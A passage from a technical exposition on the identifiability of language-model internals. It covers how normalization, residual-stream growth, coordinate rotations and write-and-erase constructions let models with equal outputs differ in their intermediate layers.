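Here c(x) is the ratio of the lengths after subtracting the means, and B acts on the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to **1**. The means can take any values. Every block in such a model also starts with LayerNorm, so each layer can add any amount along **1** without affecting later computations or the outputs.

The constant ε makes u slightly shorter than √d, by an amount that depends on the stream's length, so exact outputs do contain some information about that length. If the mean square of the stream's entries is 1 and ε is 0.00001, doubling the stream's length changes u by about four parts in a million. Models often run in 16-bit numbers, which are precise to about one part in a thousand at best. In two trained models, with d = 64 and d = 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues found that the normalized vectors had almost exactly the maximum length,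 especially in the larger model.

### What the length of the stream does inside the network

Every block in a pre-norm transformer starts by normalizing its input, so what it computes depends on the direction of the stream but not its length (again ignoring ε). According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a single entry of the stream can therefore grow very large with little effect on what the next block computes.

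The length still matters because each block adds its output to the unnormalized stream. Suppose the stream has length r, and a contribution has a part of length p perpendicular to it and a part a along it. The addition turns the stream by an angle φ, where

tan φ = p / (r + a)

A perpendicular contribution of length 5 turns a stream of length 10 by 27 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by only 3 degrees. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) derives a continuous version of this rule for a simplified transformer with only attention blocks, where the direction of a pre-norm stream turns at a speed inversely proportional to its length r.

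Streams tend to grow longer with depth, which weakens the effect of later blocks. If x_0 and all contributions have length 1 and each contribution is perpendicular to the stream so far, the first block turns the stream by 45 degrees and the hundredth by about 6 degrees. Growth can be much faster in trained models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Peri-LN* that the variance of the stream's entries grew roughly exponentially with depth in the pre-norm models they trained. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) propose in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* to track length and direction separately, so that a block's effect does not depend on the stream's length. In their experiments, standard streams became up to 120 times longer than streams in this design.

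This makes the stream vector's length harder to change in the middle of a network than at the end. Multiplying the token embeddings and all contributions by 2 doubles every stream vector and leaves the outputs unchanged. But if a second model doubles x_ℓ for only some texts, its later blocks must also double the perpendicular part of their contributions for exactly those texts to keep the later directions the same. Their outputs don't depend on the stream's length, so they can do this only if its direction distinguishes the texts that need larger contributions. This restriction disappears after the last block because nothing more is added to the stream.

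### Pre-norm and post-norm

The original transformer normalized the stream itself after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm:

x_{ℓ+1} = Norm(x_ℓ + Block_{ℓ+1}(x_ℓ))

The last stream vector is then already normalized. If it goes directly to the unembedding, x_L is the final embedding, and no length remains hidden. However, x_L is no longer a plain sum. Let s_ℓ be the root mean square by which the ℓ-th normalization divides, and let all gains be 1. After two blocks,

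x_2 = x_0/(s_1s_2) + c_1/(s_1s_2) + c_2/s_2

In a post-norm network, every later normalization rescales the earlier contributions by an amount that depends on the text. Post-norm thus removes the unknown scale factor on the sum but adds unknown scale factors to its terms. If the gains are unequal, each normalization also scales the earlier contributions differently in different coordinates.

These factors can be very small. If each contribution is perpendicular to the stream and equal to it in length, every normalization divides by √2, so after 24 blocks x_0 has a weight of only 1/4,096. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) argues that the gradient reaching the early layers shrinks at the same rate, and that this is the main reason deep post-norm models are hard to train.

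Post-norm may become more common again. Chen and Wei trained networks of more than 1,000 layers by multiplying the old stream by the number of blocks before each addition, which keeps the training signal from vanishing. *KiteNorm* (November 2026) also develops a post-norm design and describes renewed interest in post-norm. If such models replace pre-norm ones, the second premise will need input-dependent weights.

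Other recent models keep the plain sum but normalize each block's output before adding it. Kim and colleagues call this peri-norm and identify it in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Apart from the effect of the gains, every contribution then has the same length, whereas pre-norm doesn't restrict the individual terms in this way. The final normalization still hides the length of the sum.

### Language models without LayerNorm

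Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the nonlinear part of LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the divisor, which normally depends on the text, with a fixed number close to its average. Replacing every divisor at once destroyed the model's performance, so they changed one normalization at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 300 to 800 steps in total.

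The resulting models had losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's on a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of text. On the unfiltered version, the largest model's average loss rose to 130 because it failed badly on a few samples, although its median loss was close to the original model's. The method has therefore worked on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but with somewhat less robust results.

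With a fixed divisor σ, the final embedding becomes

f(x) = Γ(x_L − m(x)**1**)/σ + β

where β is the learned bias. Apart from its mean, x_L is now a linear function of f(x) plus a constant. If two such models had equal outputs and met the diversity condition in the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to **1**, one linear map and one constant shift would connect their mean-subtracted stream vectors for all texts. The factor c(x) disappears, and identifiability reaches the sum itself. But without a sphere, nothing requires the linear map to be a rotation.

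Each logit also becomes an exact sum of one term for x_0, one for every layer contribution and a constant. Researchers often use such a sum for ordinary models too by treating the divisor as fixed, a method called direct logit attribution. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the effect of subtracting a head's output from x_L and normalizing again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, compared with 58% in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. The error arises because removing one head's output changes the divisor for all the others.

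The divisor also explains how "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Medium work. These neurons have large weights but raise or lower all logits by about the same amount, which has almost no effect on the softmax output. They can still change the predictions by increasing the norm of the residual stream, which increases the divisor and shrinks the differences between logits. Fixing the activation of any one of the three strongest neurons at its average raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm.

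Removing LayerNorm did not make the effects of earlier layers easier to predict. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses a linear approximation to estimate how replacing part of the stream before a given block would change the output. Its errors in GPT-2 Small were about as large without LayerNorm as with it, which suggests that they come mainly from the other nonlinear operations in the attention and MLP blocks.

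## What fixing a sum of layer contributions says about each of them

If two models have equal outputs and a final RMSNorm, then x_L = c(x) B x′_L, where c(x) is the free scale factor and B is a rotation. In the case most favorable to the argument, c(x) = 1 for every text, and we can rotate the second model's stream so that B becomes the identity matrix. Then x_L = x′_L, so the two models have the same final total. How much does this constrain the partial totals and the layer contributions?

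### One equation for many unknowns

For each text, the equality is a single vector equation:

x_0 + c_1 + … + c_L = x′_0 + c′_1 + … + c′_L

If we know everything about the first model, the right side contains L + 1 unknown vectors. We can choose any L of them freely and solve for the remaining one. For a model with GPT-3's depth, L = 192, so we can choose 192 of the 193 vectors freely.

Two models with two blocks each can both have x_0 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (1, 3) for the same text. In the first model, the first block adds (0, 3) and the second adds nothing, so x_1 = (1, 3). In the second model, the first block adds (0, −7) and the second adds (0, 10), so x_1 = (1, −7). The contributions sum to (0, 3) in both models, but the individual contributions and the intermediate vectors differ.

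This count overstates the freedom of a real network, because each contribution is a function of the stream. The same weights must produce suitable contributions for all texts, so c_1 cannot be set separately for each one, and a change to x_1 also changes the input of every later block. These restrictions come from what the blocks can compute, not from the fixed sum. The next section constructs complete networks whose later blocks compensate for changes to x_1.

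The same problem affects direct logit attribution, which *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses to study the blocks of a single model. Two models with equal outputs must have the same total logits, up to a constant for each text, but their individual blocks can contribute different amounts to that total.

Trained models write vectors that later layers partly remove. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of neighboring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show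 the effect.

If two contributions have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. This is far more than chance would produce, since the cosine of two random vectors with 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of about 0.016. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed in response, so the effect depends directly on the preceding layer. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%. The middle of the stream therefore contains material that only partly survives into x_L, and we cannot tell from equal final totals how much of it each model added.

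### A bound from the later additions

The argument is stronger for the stream than for individual contributions. Let s_ℓ = c_{ℓ+1} + … + c_L be everything that the blocks after ℓ add. Then x_ℓ = x_L − s_ℓ, and because the two models have the same x_L,

|x_ℓ − x′_ℓ| = |s_ℓ − s′_ℓ| ≤ |s_ℓ| + |s′_ℓ|

Two networks can therefore differ at layer ℓ by at most the combined size of their later additions. If the last few blocks add little in both networks, the streams just before those blocks must be nearly equal. In the terms of the first section, this is near-identifiability up to a rotation, with ε = |s_ℓ| + |s′_ℓ|.

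The bound depends on the size of the later additions in both models, and equal outputs do not limit that size. In the two-block example, the second model's last block adds a vector of length 10, so the bound allows a difference of 10 between the two values of x_1, and the actual difference is 10. To get a useful bound, we have to assume that both models' streams grow at a moderate rate.

If x_ℓ and x′_ℓ both have length r_ℓ, they are at most 2r_ℓ apart, whatever the models compute. If the later additions also have the same size in both models, the bound from the fixed sum improves on this only when |s_ℓ| < r_ℓ.

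A growing stream makes this condition hard to meet. To lengthen the stream from r_ℓ to r_L, the later additions need a combined length of at least r_L − r_ℓ, and they achieve this minimum only if their sum points exactly along x_ℓ. The bound can therefore say something only where the stream already has more than half its final length. If the sum of the later additions is perpendicular to x_ℓ, Pythagoras's theorem gives

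|s_ℓ|² = r_L² − r_ℓ²

and the stream must already have more than 1/√2, or about 71%, of its final length. If the later layers on balance erase part of x_ℓ, their additions must be larger still, and the bound fails even closer to the end.

### How fast the stream grows

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, so its length k layers before the end is about r_L/1.045^k, where r_L is the final length. The stream has more than half its final length only in the last 15 layers, because 1.045^15 is 1.94 and 1.045^16 is 2.02. With perpendicular additions, the threshold is 1/√2 of the final length, and the stream exceeds it only in the last 7 layers, because √2 lies between 1.045^7 (1.36) and 1.045^8 (1.42).

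Suppose the final stream has length 100 and the later additions are perpendicular to the earlier stream. Five layers before the end, the stream has length 80 and the later additions have length 60. The bound limits the difference between the two models' streams to 119, compared with 160 from the lengths alone. Ten layers before the end, the stream has length 64 and the later additions have length 77. The bound is then 153, which is weaker than the 129 from the lengths alone.

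Angles give the same limit of 7 layers. With perpendicular additions, the angle θ between x_ℓ and x_L satisfies cos θ = r_ℓ/r_L. The two models' vectors can lie on opposite sides of x_L, so the angle between them can reach 2θ. This maximum is 34 degrees one layer before the end and passes 90 degrees eight layers before the end. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so at that point the bound no longer rules out that the two streams are unrelated.

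The limit of 15 layers is unrealistically generous. If the later additions only lengthened the stream without changing its direction, the final normalization would remove their effect, and the last 15 layers would not influence the predictions. The limit of 7 also involves some extrapolation, because the measured rate of 4.5% covers only layers 5 to 41, not the last 7, and excludes the first token.

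Newer measurements mostly show faster growth. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, report growth of 7.7% per layer in Gemma-2-2B, 11.1% in GPT-2 small and 32.6% in Qwen3-8B-Base, over the layers they analyzed. The table applies the calculation above to each rate, as if the rate stayed constant through the last layer.

| Model | Layers | Growth per layer | Layers the bound can reach, at most | With perpendicular additions |
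|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 4.5% | 15 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 7.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 11.1% | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 32.6% | 2 | 1 |

Growth at a constant rate is only an approximation, and the actual pattern is often worse for the bound. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers change the stream's length a lot and the middle layers change it little, according to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) describes a two-stage pattern in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, in which the length rises in roughly the last quarter of the layers. If the last layer alone doubles the stream's length, the bound gives no information about any earlier layer, even if the middle layers add very little. Small additions in the middle imply that the streams at neighboring layers are similar within one model, but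 not that two models' streams are similar there.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten math problems. Relative to the length of the stream, contributions dropped sharply around the middle of the network, stayed small, and grew again in the last few layers. They pointed partly against the stream in much of the first half, erasing some of it, and partly along it in the second half. The second half is therefore more favorable to the bound than the perpendicular case, until the large contributions at the end.

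Theory does not guarantee slower growth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, if training includes weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the average size of the entries in the last stream vector of a pre-norm transformer grows at most exponentially with the number of layers. The base of the exponential depends on the strength of the penalty. All the rates in the table are compatible with this upper limit, so it does not establish that the bound extends to the middle layers.

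All these comparisons use the full length of the stream vectors, which can make the bound look better than it is. If the stream vectors of all texts share a large common part, the differences between texts are much smaller than the vectors. A bound of 119 on vectors of length 80 would then allow two models to arrange their texts in completely different ways.

### One rotation for all layers

The skip connection, which carries the old stream vector past each block, restricts coordinates more than it restricts content. In a network without skip connections, where x_{ℓ+1} = Block_{ℓ+1}(Norm(x_ℓ)), we can choose a different rotation Q_ℓ for each layer, multiply the matrices that write x_ℓ by Q_ℓ, and multiply the matrices that read it by the inverse rotation. If we leave the last layer's output unrotated, the final embedding stays the same, while every earlier layer uses its own coordinate system.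 Knowing how two models' final coordinates correspond then doesn't tell us how their coordinates correspond at earlier layers.

With a skip connection, the rotated network would need to produce

Q_{ℓ+1} x_{ℓ+1} = Q_{ℓ+1} x_ℓ + Q_{ℓ+1} c_{ℓ+1}

But the skip connection passes on Q_ℓ x_ℓ instead of Q_{ℓ+1} x_ℓ. The block would have to add the difference, (Q_{ℓ+1} − Q_ℓ) x_ℓ, and rotating its existing matrices does not produce that term. The difference is zero only if both layers use the same rotation.

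*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) derives the remaining change of coordinates, x′_ℓ = aQx_ℓ at every layer. It combines two changes from the earlier sections, a rotation Q of the whole stream and a uniform scaling by a positive number a. Unlike the scale factor c(x) at the end of the network, a is the same for all texts.

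The skip connection is not sufficient by itself. In a residual network with linear blocks, x_{ℓ+1} = (I + W_ℓ)x_ℓ, where I is the identity matrix. As Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, point out, we can choose an invertible matrix M_ℓ for each layer and replace W_ℓ by

M_{ℓ+1}(I + W_ℓ)M_ℓ⁻¹ − I

Here the block can supply the missing term because that term is also linear. Jeong and colleagues argue that a nonlinear block cannot supply it, so only one global change of coordinates remains possible.

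They tested this by training 16-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits. For each weight matrix, they found the input direction to which it responds most strongly, then compared these directions between neighboring layers. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.96 with skip connections and ReLU, 0.26 with skip connections and linear blocks, and 0.36 with ReLU but no skip connections. Rotating the coordinates of individual layers after training did not harm the linear network but broke the one with ReLU.

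Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar pattern. The average cosine between neighboring layers was 0.61 to 0.82 for four of the five kinds of matrix that read from the stream, but only 0.13 for the value matrices, which select the information that attention moves between positions. Jeong and colleagues attribute this exception to the lack of a nonlinear function acting directly on the values. These measurements support the idea of a shared coordinate system, but they describe directions within a single network and do not compare what two networks write in that system.

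The original argument works if the second model comes from the first by the change of coordinates that Li and Shen describe, because Q can then be found from its last layer and gives the map at every other layer. But equal outputs do not imply that one model is a rotated copy of the other. The two-block models in the earlier example share the same coordinates, yet their vectors x_1 differ. Similarly, two models could use the same direction at every depth to represent that a text is in French, while one writes along it in layer 5 and the other in layer 25.

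One shared rotation can help merge separately trained models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, aligned independently trained GPT-2 models using one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream and separate matchings of neurons and attention heads in each layer. They could then interpolate between the models' weights with little or no increase in loss. Li and Shen got the same result with language models of 160 million parameters, and found small increases in loss for models with billions of parameters. Both groups adjusted the alignment to minimize the loss of the interpolated models, so their results show that a good shared rotation exists, but not that the outputs determine it.

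### Gains and signed permutations

RMSNorm's gains can greatly restrict the possible shared rotations, because the gains generally do not commute with a rotation. For example, if two coordinates have gains of 1 and 2, rotating the diagonal matrix of gains by 45 degrees gives diagonal entries of 1.5 and off-diagonal entries of size 0.5. RMSNorm cannot represent the off-diagonal entries because it has only one gain per coordinate.

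*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains stay explicit and no two coordinates have identical gains in every normalization layer, the only coordinate changes that preserve the model's function are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. LayerNorm allows only reordering and a sign flip of all coordinates at once, because flipping individual signs would change the mean that it subtracts. Sweeney found no two coordinates with identical gains in every normalization layer in any of five public RMSNorm models. In a test on seven models, the permitted changes altered the logits by at most 0.00013, while flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, caused an error of 105.8.

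This result concerns how a model stores its weights. Moving the gains into the matrices that follow restores the full set of rotations, so two models with equal outputs can still have streams that differ by any rotation unless something prevents that move.

Separately pretrained models do not seem to share their coordinate axes either. Sweeney compared Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, and two versions of TinyLlama with each other. Signed permutations of the full residual stream failed on held-out data, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had stable matches. Models fine-tuned from the same base model largely kept its coordinates.

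### Tied input and output embeddings

Some models, such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2, use the same table for token embeddings and unembeddings, while Llama 3.1 8B has two separate tables. In the simplest model with a shared table, a text that ends in token y has x_0 = g(y), so anything that equal outputs imply about the unembeddings also applies to the initial value of the residual stream.

The linear identifiability theorem gives g(y) − g(y_0) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹(g′(y) − g′(y_0)). Moving the terms for the pivot y_0 to the right side gives

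g(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g′(y) + b, with b = g(y_0) − (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g′(y_0)

The offset b is the same for every token. If both models tie their embeddings, then

x_0 = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ x′_0 + b

Equal outputs now pin the stream at both ends, apart from the length of x_L.

The maps between the two models can differ at the bottom and top of the residual stream. In the earlier example with three tokens and no normalization, the unembeddings were (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2) in the first model and (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the second. If these are also the token embeddings, a second-model vector (p, q) corresponds to the first-model vector (p + 1, p + 2q) at the bottom of the stream. At the top, it corresponds to (p − q/2, q/2).

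Normalization brings the two maps closer together. With a final RMSNorm, A = ΓBΓ′⁻¹, and therefore (Aᵀ)⁻¹ = Γ⁻¹BΓ′. If all the gains in the final normalization layer are 1 in both models, this is simply B, and

x_0 = B x′_0 + b and x_L = c(x) B x′_L

The same rotation then maps one model's input and final embeddings to the other's. This follows from equal outputs and tied embeddings, without any assumption about the blocks in between.

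Unequal final gains make the maps different again, but they also limit which rotations can be applied to the whole network. Multiplying the final gains into the unembeddings leaves the token embeddings unchanged in a model with separate tables, but changes them in a tied model. If a tied model has a rotated copy that is also tied, with x′_ℓ = aQx_ℓ at every layer, equal logits require aQᵀΓ′Q = Γ under the diversity condition. Since Γ and Γ′ are both diagonal, Q must be a signed permutation if the final gains all differ from one another. The gains of the other normalization layers do not affect this result, because they can still be multiplied into the matrices that follow them.

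Fixing x_0 still constrains the middle of the network very little. In these models, x_0 depends only on the last token and, in GPT-2, its position. The texts "Paris is in" and "She believes in" therefore have the same x_0, if we ignore position. All differences between them at the last token come from the layer contributions. Fixing x_0 and the final embedding fixes only the sum of these contributions, which gives one equation for L unknown vectors.

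The size of the additions up to layer ℓ also gives a lower bound on x_ℓ. If these additions are perpendicular to x_0 and b = 0, two models' streams can become perpendicular to each other once their length has grown by a factor of √2. At 4.5% growth per layer, this again takes about 8 layers. It can happen much sooner in models whose first layer changes the length as strongly as *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* describes for Pythia-410m.

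### Several streams instead of one

The parallel streams of DeepSeek-V4 are a form of hyper-connections. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, give the update rule for this design, which in the notation used here is

X_{ℓ+1} = X_ℓ H_{ℓ+1} + c_{ℓ+1} p_{ℓ+1}ᵀ

The matrix X_ℓ has one column for each of the n streams. The n × n matrix H_{ℓ+1} mixes the streams, and the vector p_{ℓ+1} contains the new contribution's weight in each stream. Both H_{ℓ+1} and p_{ℓ+1} vary with the text. Both versions of DeepSeek-V4 use four streams, according to Raschka.

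To produce a final embedding with d entries, the model must combine its streams at the end. *mHC-SSM* (2026), which applies the design to state space models, takes a weighted sum of the streams and then normalizes it. With four streams, the last state contains 4d numbers, but the output depends on only d combinations of them. If two streams have equal weights in the sum, adding a vector to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the output unchanged. Equal outputs therefore no longer imply equal last states, even if we ignore differences in length.

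One total can still follow a simple equation. DeepSeek's variant, which *mHC* (2025) introduced, requires H to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are not negative and every row and column sums to 1. Mixing then moves content between streams without changing their sum. If we write t_ℓ for the sum of the n streams, the update rule gives

t_{ℓ+1} = t_ℓ + (sum of the entries of p_{ℓ+1}) c_{ℓ+1}

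If the final step weights all streams equally, equal outputs constrain t_L as they constrain x_L in an ordinary model. The bound from later additions then applies to t_ℓ, although each contribution now has a weight that depends on the text. The bound does not constrain how t_ℓ is divided among the streams.

Multiple streams also restore some freedom to change coordinates at each layer. A rotation of the d coordinates must still be the same at all layers and in all streams, because H mixes whole streams, not coordinates. But we can reorder the streams differently at each layer if we reorder the rows and columns of H and the entries of p to match, because H stays doubly stochastic. Four streams have 24 possible orders at each layer. "Stream 2" in one layer therefore need not correspond to "stream 2" in another layer or another model.

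The mixing may be weak in trained models. *cmHC* (2026) describes mixing matrices that often stay close to the identity, so the streams hardly interact and each is nearly an ordinary running sum with its own weights. *cmHC* proposes a stricter constraint on H that makes the streams mix more, which would move such models further from separate running sums.

González-Martínez and colleagues' own design keeps the stream as a plain sum and adds a separate memory of earlier layer outputs. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, it predicted text better than a standard transformer, *mHC* and Attention Residuals. Because each block also reads from the memory, two models with the same x_ℓ could still compute different contributions afterward, even if their later blocks are identical.

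Attention Residuals removes the running sum that the bound relies on, because its learned weights differ from block to block. An output may have a weight of 0.9 in a middle block's input but 0.01 at the end, so subtracting the later contributions from the final vector does not recover the middle block's input. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with a partial version of this design. The model adds outputs without learned weights within groups of four transformer layers and uses learned weights to combine the groups, so a plain running sum exists only inside each group.

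## Networks with equal outputs and different intermediate layers

Many different intermediate vectors can lead to the same final sum, but a network can produce them only if its blocks can compute the necessary contributions from the residual stream. Small examples show that they often can. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. They add that if the outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

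### Writing a term and erasing it

Suppose the stream at one position has two entries, (a, b), and passes through two blocks. In a plain network, both blocks add nothing. In a write-and-erase network, one block adds (0, a²) and the next subtracts it:

(a, b) → (a, b + a²) → (a, b)

The first block leaves a unchanged, so the second can compute a² again and remove it. After the second block, both networks have the same stream for every input, so their outputs are equal if everything after these blocks is the same. Between the two blocks, their streams differ by (0, a²).

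Ignoring normalization, the MLP blocks of Llama models can do this exactly. Each neuron in such a block multiplies two linear functions of the input, after passing one of them through the function SiLU(v) = v/(1 + e^(−v)). Two neurons are enough to compute a square, because

SiLU(a)·a + SiLU(−a)·(−a) = a²

The erasing block uses the same two neurons with negated output weights. The plain network can also contain these neurons, with their output weights set to zero. The two networks then have the same architecture, so requiring a shared architecture does not rule out the construction.

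The map from (a, b) to (a, b + a²) is smooth and one-to-one, but it is not linear. If a and b are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], b has variance 1/3 and a² has variance 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45. Since a² is uncorrelated with both a and b, the best linear prediction of b + a² from the plain network's stream is b + 1/3. It explains

(1/3) / (1/3 + 4/45) = 15/19

or about 79% of the variance. If the first block adds ka² instead of a², the share falls to 15/(15 + 4k²), which is 29% for k = 3 and 3.6% for k = 10. By choosing k, we can bring the linear agreement in this entry as close to zero as we like without changing the outputs.

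In the plain network, a linear probe can recover b by copying the second entry. In the write-and-erase network with k = 10, the best linear probe between the two blocks explains 3.6% of the variance of b, although the stream there still determines b exactly.

### The same example with normalization

The two-entry example fails in a pre-norm transformer because RMSNorm turns both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) into (1, 1). The first block therefore adds the same vector to both, even though a² is 0.25 for the first and 0.0625 for the second.

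A third entry that always equals 1 solves this problem. Normalization multiplies all three entries by the same factor, so dividing the first by the third gives a. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71, 1.41). After the first block adds a² to the second entry, the stream is (0.5, 0.75, 1), which becomes (0.64, 0.96, 1.29). The ratio of the first entry to the third is 0.5 both times, so the second block can compute the same a² and subtract it. The two networks' streams are then equal again, and so are their final embeddings.

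With LayerNorm, two constant entries, 0 and 1, serve the same purpose. Subtracting the mean preserves the differences between entries, so (first entry − zero entry)/(one entry − zero entry) again gives a.

An MLP cannot generally divide two numbers exactly, but in this example the third normalized entry never falls below 0.7, so the squared ratio is continuous and an MLP can approximate it as closely as we like. For any finite set of prompts, a wide enough ReLU MLP can produce the required values exactly.

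### What a later block can erase

The construction works only if the later block can compute what it has to erase. If the first block adds (0, −b) to the stream (a, b), the stream becomes (a, 0), and a later MLP cannot restore b. An attention block could restore b only if the information was still available at another position.

Erasing a term can be harder than writing it, even if no information is lost. Suppose a block changes one entry from a to z = a + a³. This map is one-to-one, but the later block receives only z, so finding the term to subtract, a³, requires solving a cubic equation. That term is 1 when z = 2 and 8 when z = 10. An MLP can approximate this function over a limited range, but undoing a more complicated change could take more neurons than the block has. The a² example avoids this difficulty because a itself stays in the stream.

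Any blocks between the write and the erasure also receive the altered stream, and they have to produce their usual contributions from it to keep the outputs equal. With RMSNorm, the altered entry affects even a block whose weights on that entry are zero, because it changes the scale of the other entries. If k = 10, a = 1 and b = 0, the first block changes the stream from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 10, 1). The stream becomes about 7 times longer, so the other entries are about 7 times smaller after normalization.

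Changing a long stretch of layers is therefore harder than changing the stream between two neighboring blocks. The theorems in the next section show that limiting how strongly the later blocks can distort distances rules out large changes of this kind.

### Different weights with the same stream

Many changes to a network leave both its outputs and its stream unchanged. Khilar gives examples in a toy model with one MLP block just before the final normalization. The stream has 64 entries, but the inputs fill only an 8-dimensional subspace. The MLP has 32 neurons, so its first weight matrix has 32 × 64 = 2,048 entries.

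Changing how the first weight matrix acts on the 56 dimensions perpendicular to the inputs does not affect anything the network computes. Such a change has 32 × 56 = 1,792 free parameters, so the outputs leave 87.5% of the matrix undetermined. In Khilar's test, a large change of this kind altered the logits only by rounding error, about 10⁻¹⁴.

The percentage is this high because the inputs use only an eighth of the available dimensions. If the inputs to a block filled 757 of 768 dimensions, as the logits of GPT-2 Small do, the same calculation would give 1.4%.

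Khilar also widened the MLP from 32 to 34 neurons by adding two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so their outputs cancel. This changes the list of neuron activations inside the MLP but leaves the layer contribution and the residual stream unchanged.

Another of Khilar's changes does alter the stream. In the toy model, a matrix B turns an 8-dimensional content vector s into the input x = Bs. Replacing B by BR, where R is any invertible 8 × 8 matrix, leaves the set of possible inputs unchanged but assigns them to different content vectors. An attacker who sees only the set of possible outputs cannot detect the change. But the output for a particular s generally changes, so the two networks do not have equal outputs in the sense of the identifiability theorem.

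The canceling neurons become a write-and-erase pair if we put them into successive MLP blocks. The neuron in the earlier block adds v·tanh(w·x) to the stream, and the neuron in the later block subtracts it. Without normalization, this works if w is perpendicular to v, so that the addition doesn't change w·x, and if nothing else reads the direction v before the subtraction. Compared with putting both neurons in one block, this changes the stream between the two blocks but not the network's outputs.

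Equal outputs give a minimum dimension for each earlier layer, but they do not determine how the vectors are arranged. In Khilar's toy model, the final embeddings span 40 dimensions, but around any point they vary in only 7 or 8 directions, which matches the 8-dimensional content. A smooth function cannot increase the number of directions in which its input varies, so the stream at every earlier layer, taking all positions together, must vary in at least as many directions as the final embedding.

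### All solutions of a two-layer linear network

For deep nonlinear networks, nobody has a complete list of the weights that give the same outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived such a list for a network with two layers, no skip connection and no nonlinear function:

y = W₂W₁x, with hidden vector h = W₁x

In a linear network with two weight matrices, different pairs of matrices can minimize the mean squared error on the same training data. For example, if a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and the task is y = 6x, then W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 3 solve it, but so do W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 6.

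For the general case, let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map from inputs to outputs. The columns of V are the r input directions that matter for the task. Every solution then has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁P_i + Γ₂P_u

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

The first terms of the two matrices together produce the correct output. Q can be any matrix with r linearly independent columns, and its pseudoinverse Q⁺ undoes it, so the product of the two terms is always USVᵀ. P_i projects onto input directions that occur in the data but do not affect the correct output, and P_u onto directions that never occur. H contains the hidden vectors of all training inputs, so the term with Γ₃ acts only on hidden directions that no training input produces. We can choose Γ₂ and Γ₃ freely, and Γ₁ subject to one condition on its rank.

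Ψ corrects for irrelevant input. The first layer may write this input into the hidden directions that carry the answer, as long as it also writes enough of it into other hidden directions. The second layer can then use the copy in those other directions to cancel the interference, even in a purely linear network. The condition on Γ₁ ensures that this is possible.

Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom in the hidden layer with 16 items from a hierarchy of categories such as plants and animals. Each item had a random 16-entry input vector and a 31-entry target vector that described its place in the hierarchy. For a network with 16 hidden units, they found an optimal solution in which the 16 × 16 table of hidden activations forms a picture of an elephant. The similarities between the hidden vectors reflect this picture instead of the hierarchy that the network has learned to output.

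The elephant shows that equal outputs do not fix distances and angles in the hidden layer. It does not rule out linear agreement, because a linear map can usually fit 16 vectors in 16 dimensions perfectly.

Another task in the same paper does rule out linear agreement. It had 4 inputs with 6 entries each, 2 outputs and 16 hidden units. A network that carries irrelevant input along can have hidden vectors that span 4 dimensions, while those in a minimal solution span only 2. No linear map can recover the 4-dimensional vectors from the 2-dimensional ones. In the experiments, linear predictions in this direction were the least accurate of all comparisons between networks that computed the same function.

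### Preferences that determine the hidden geometry

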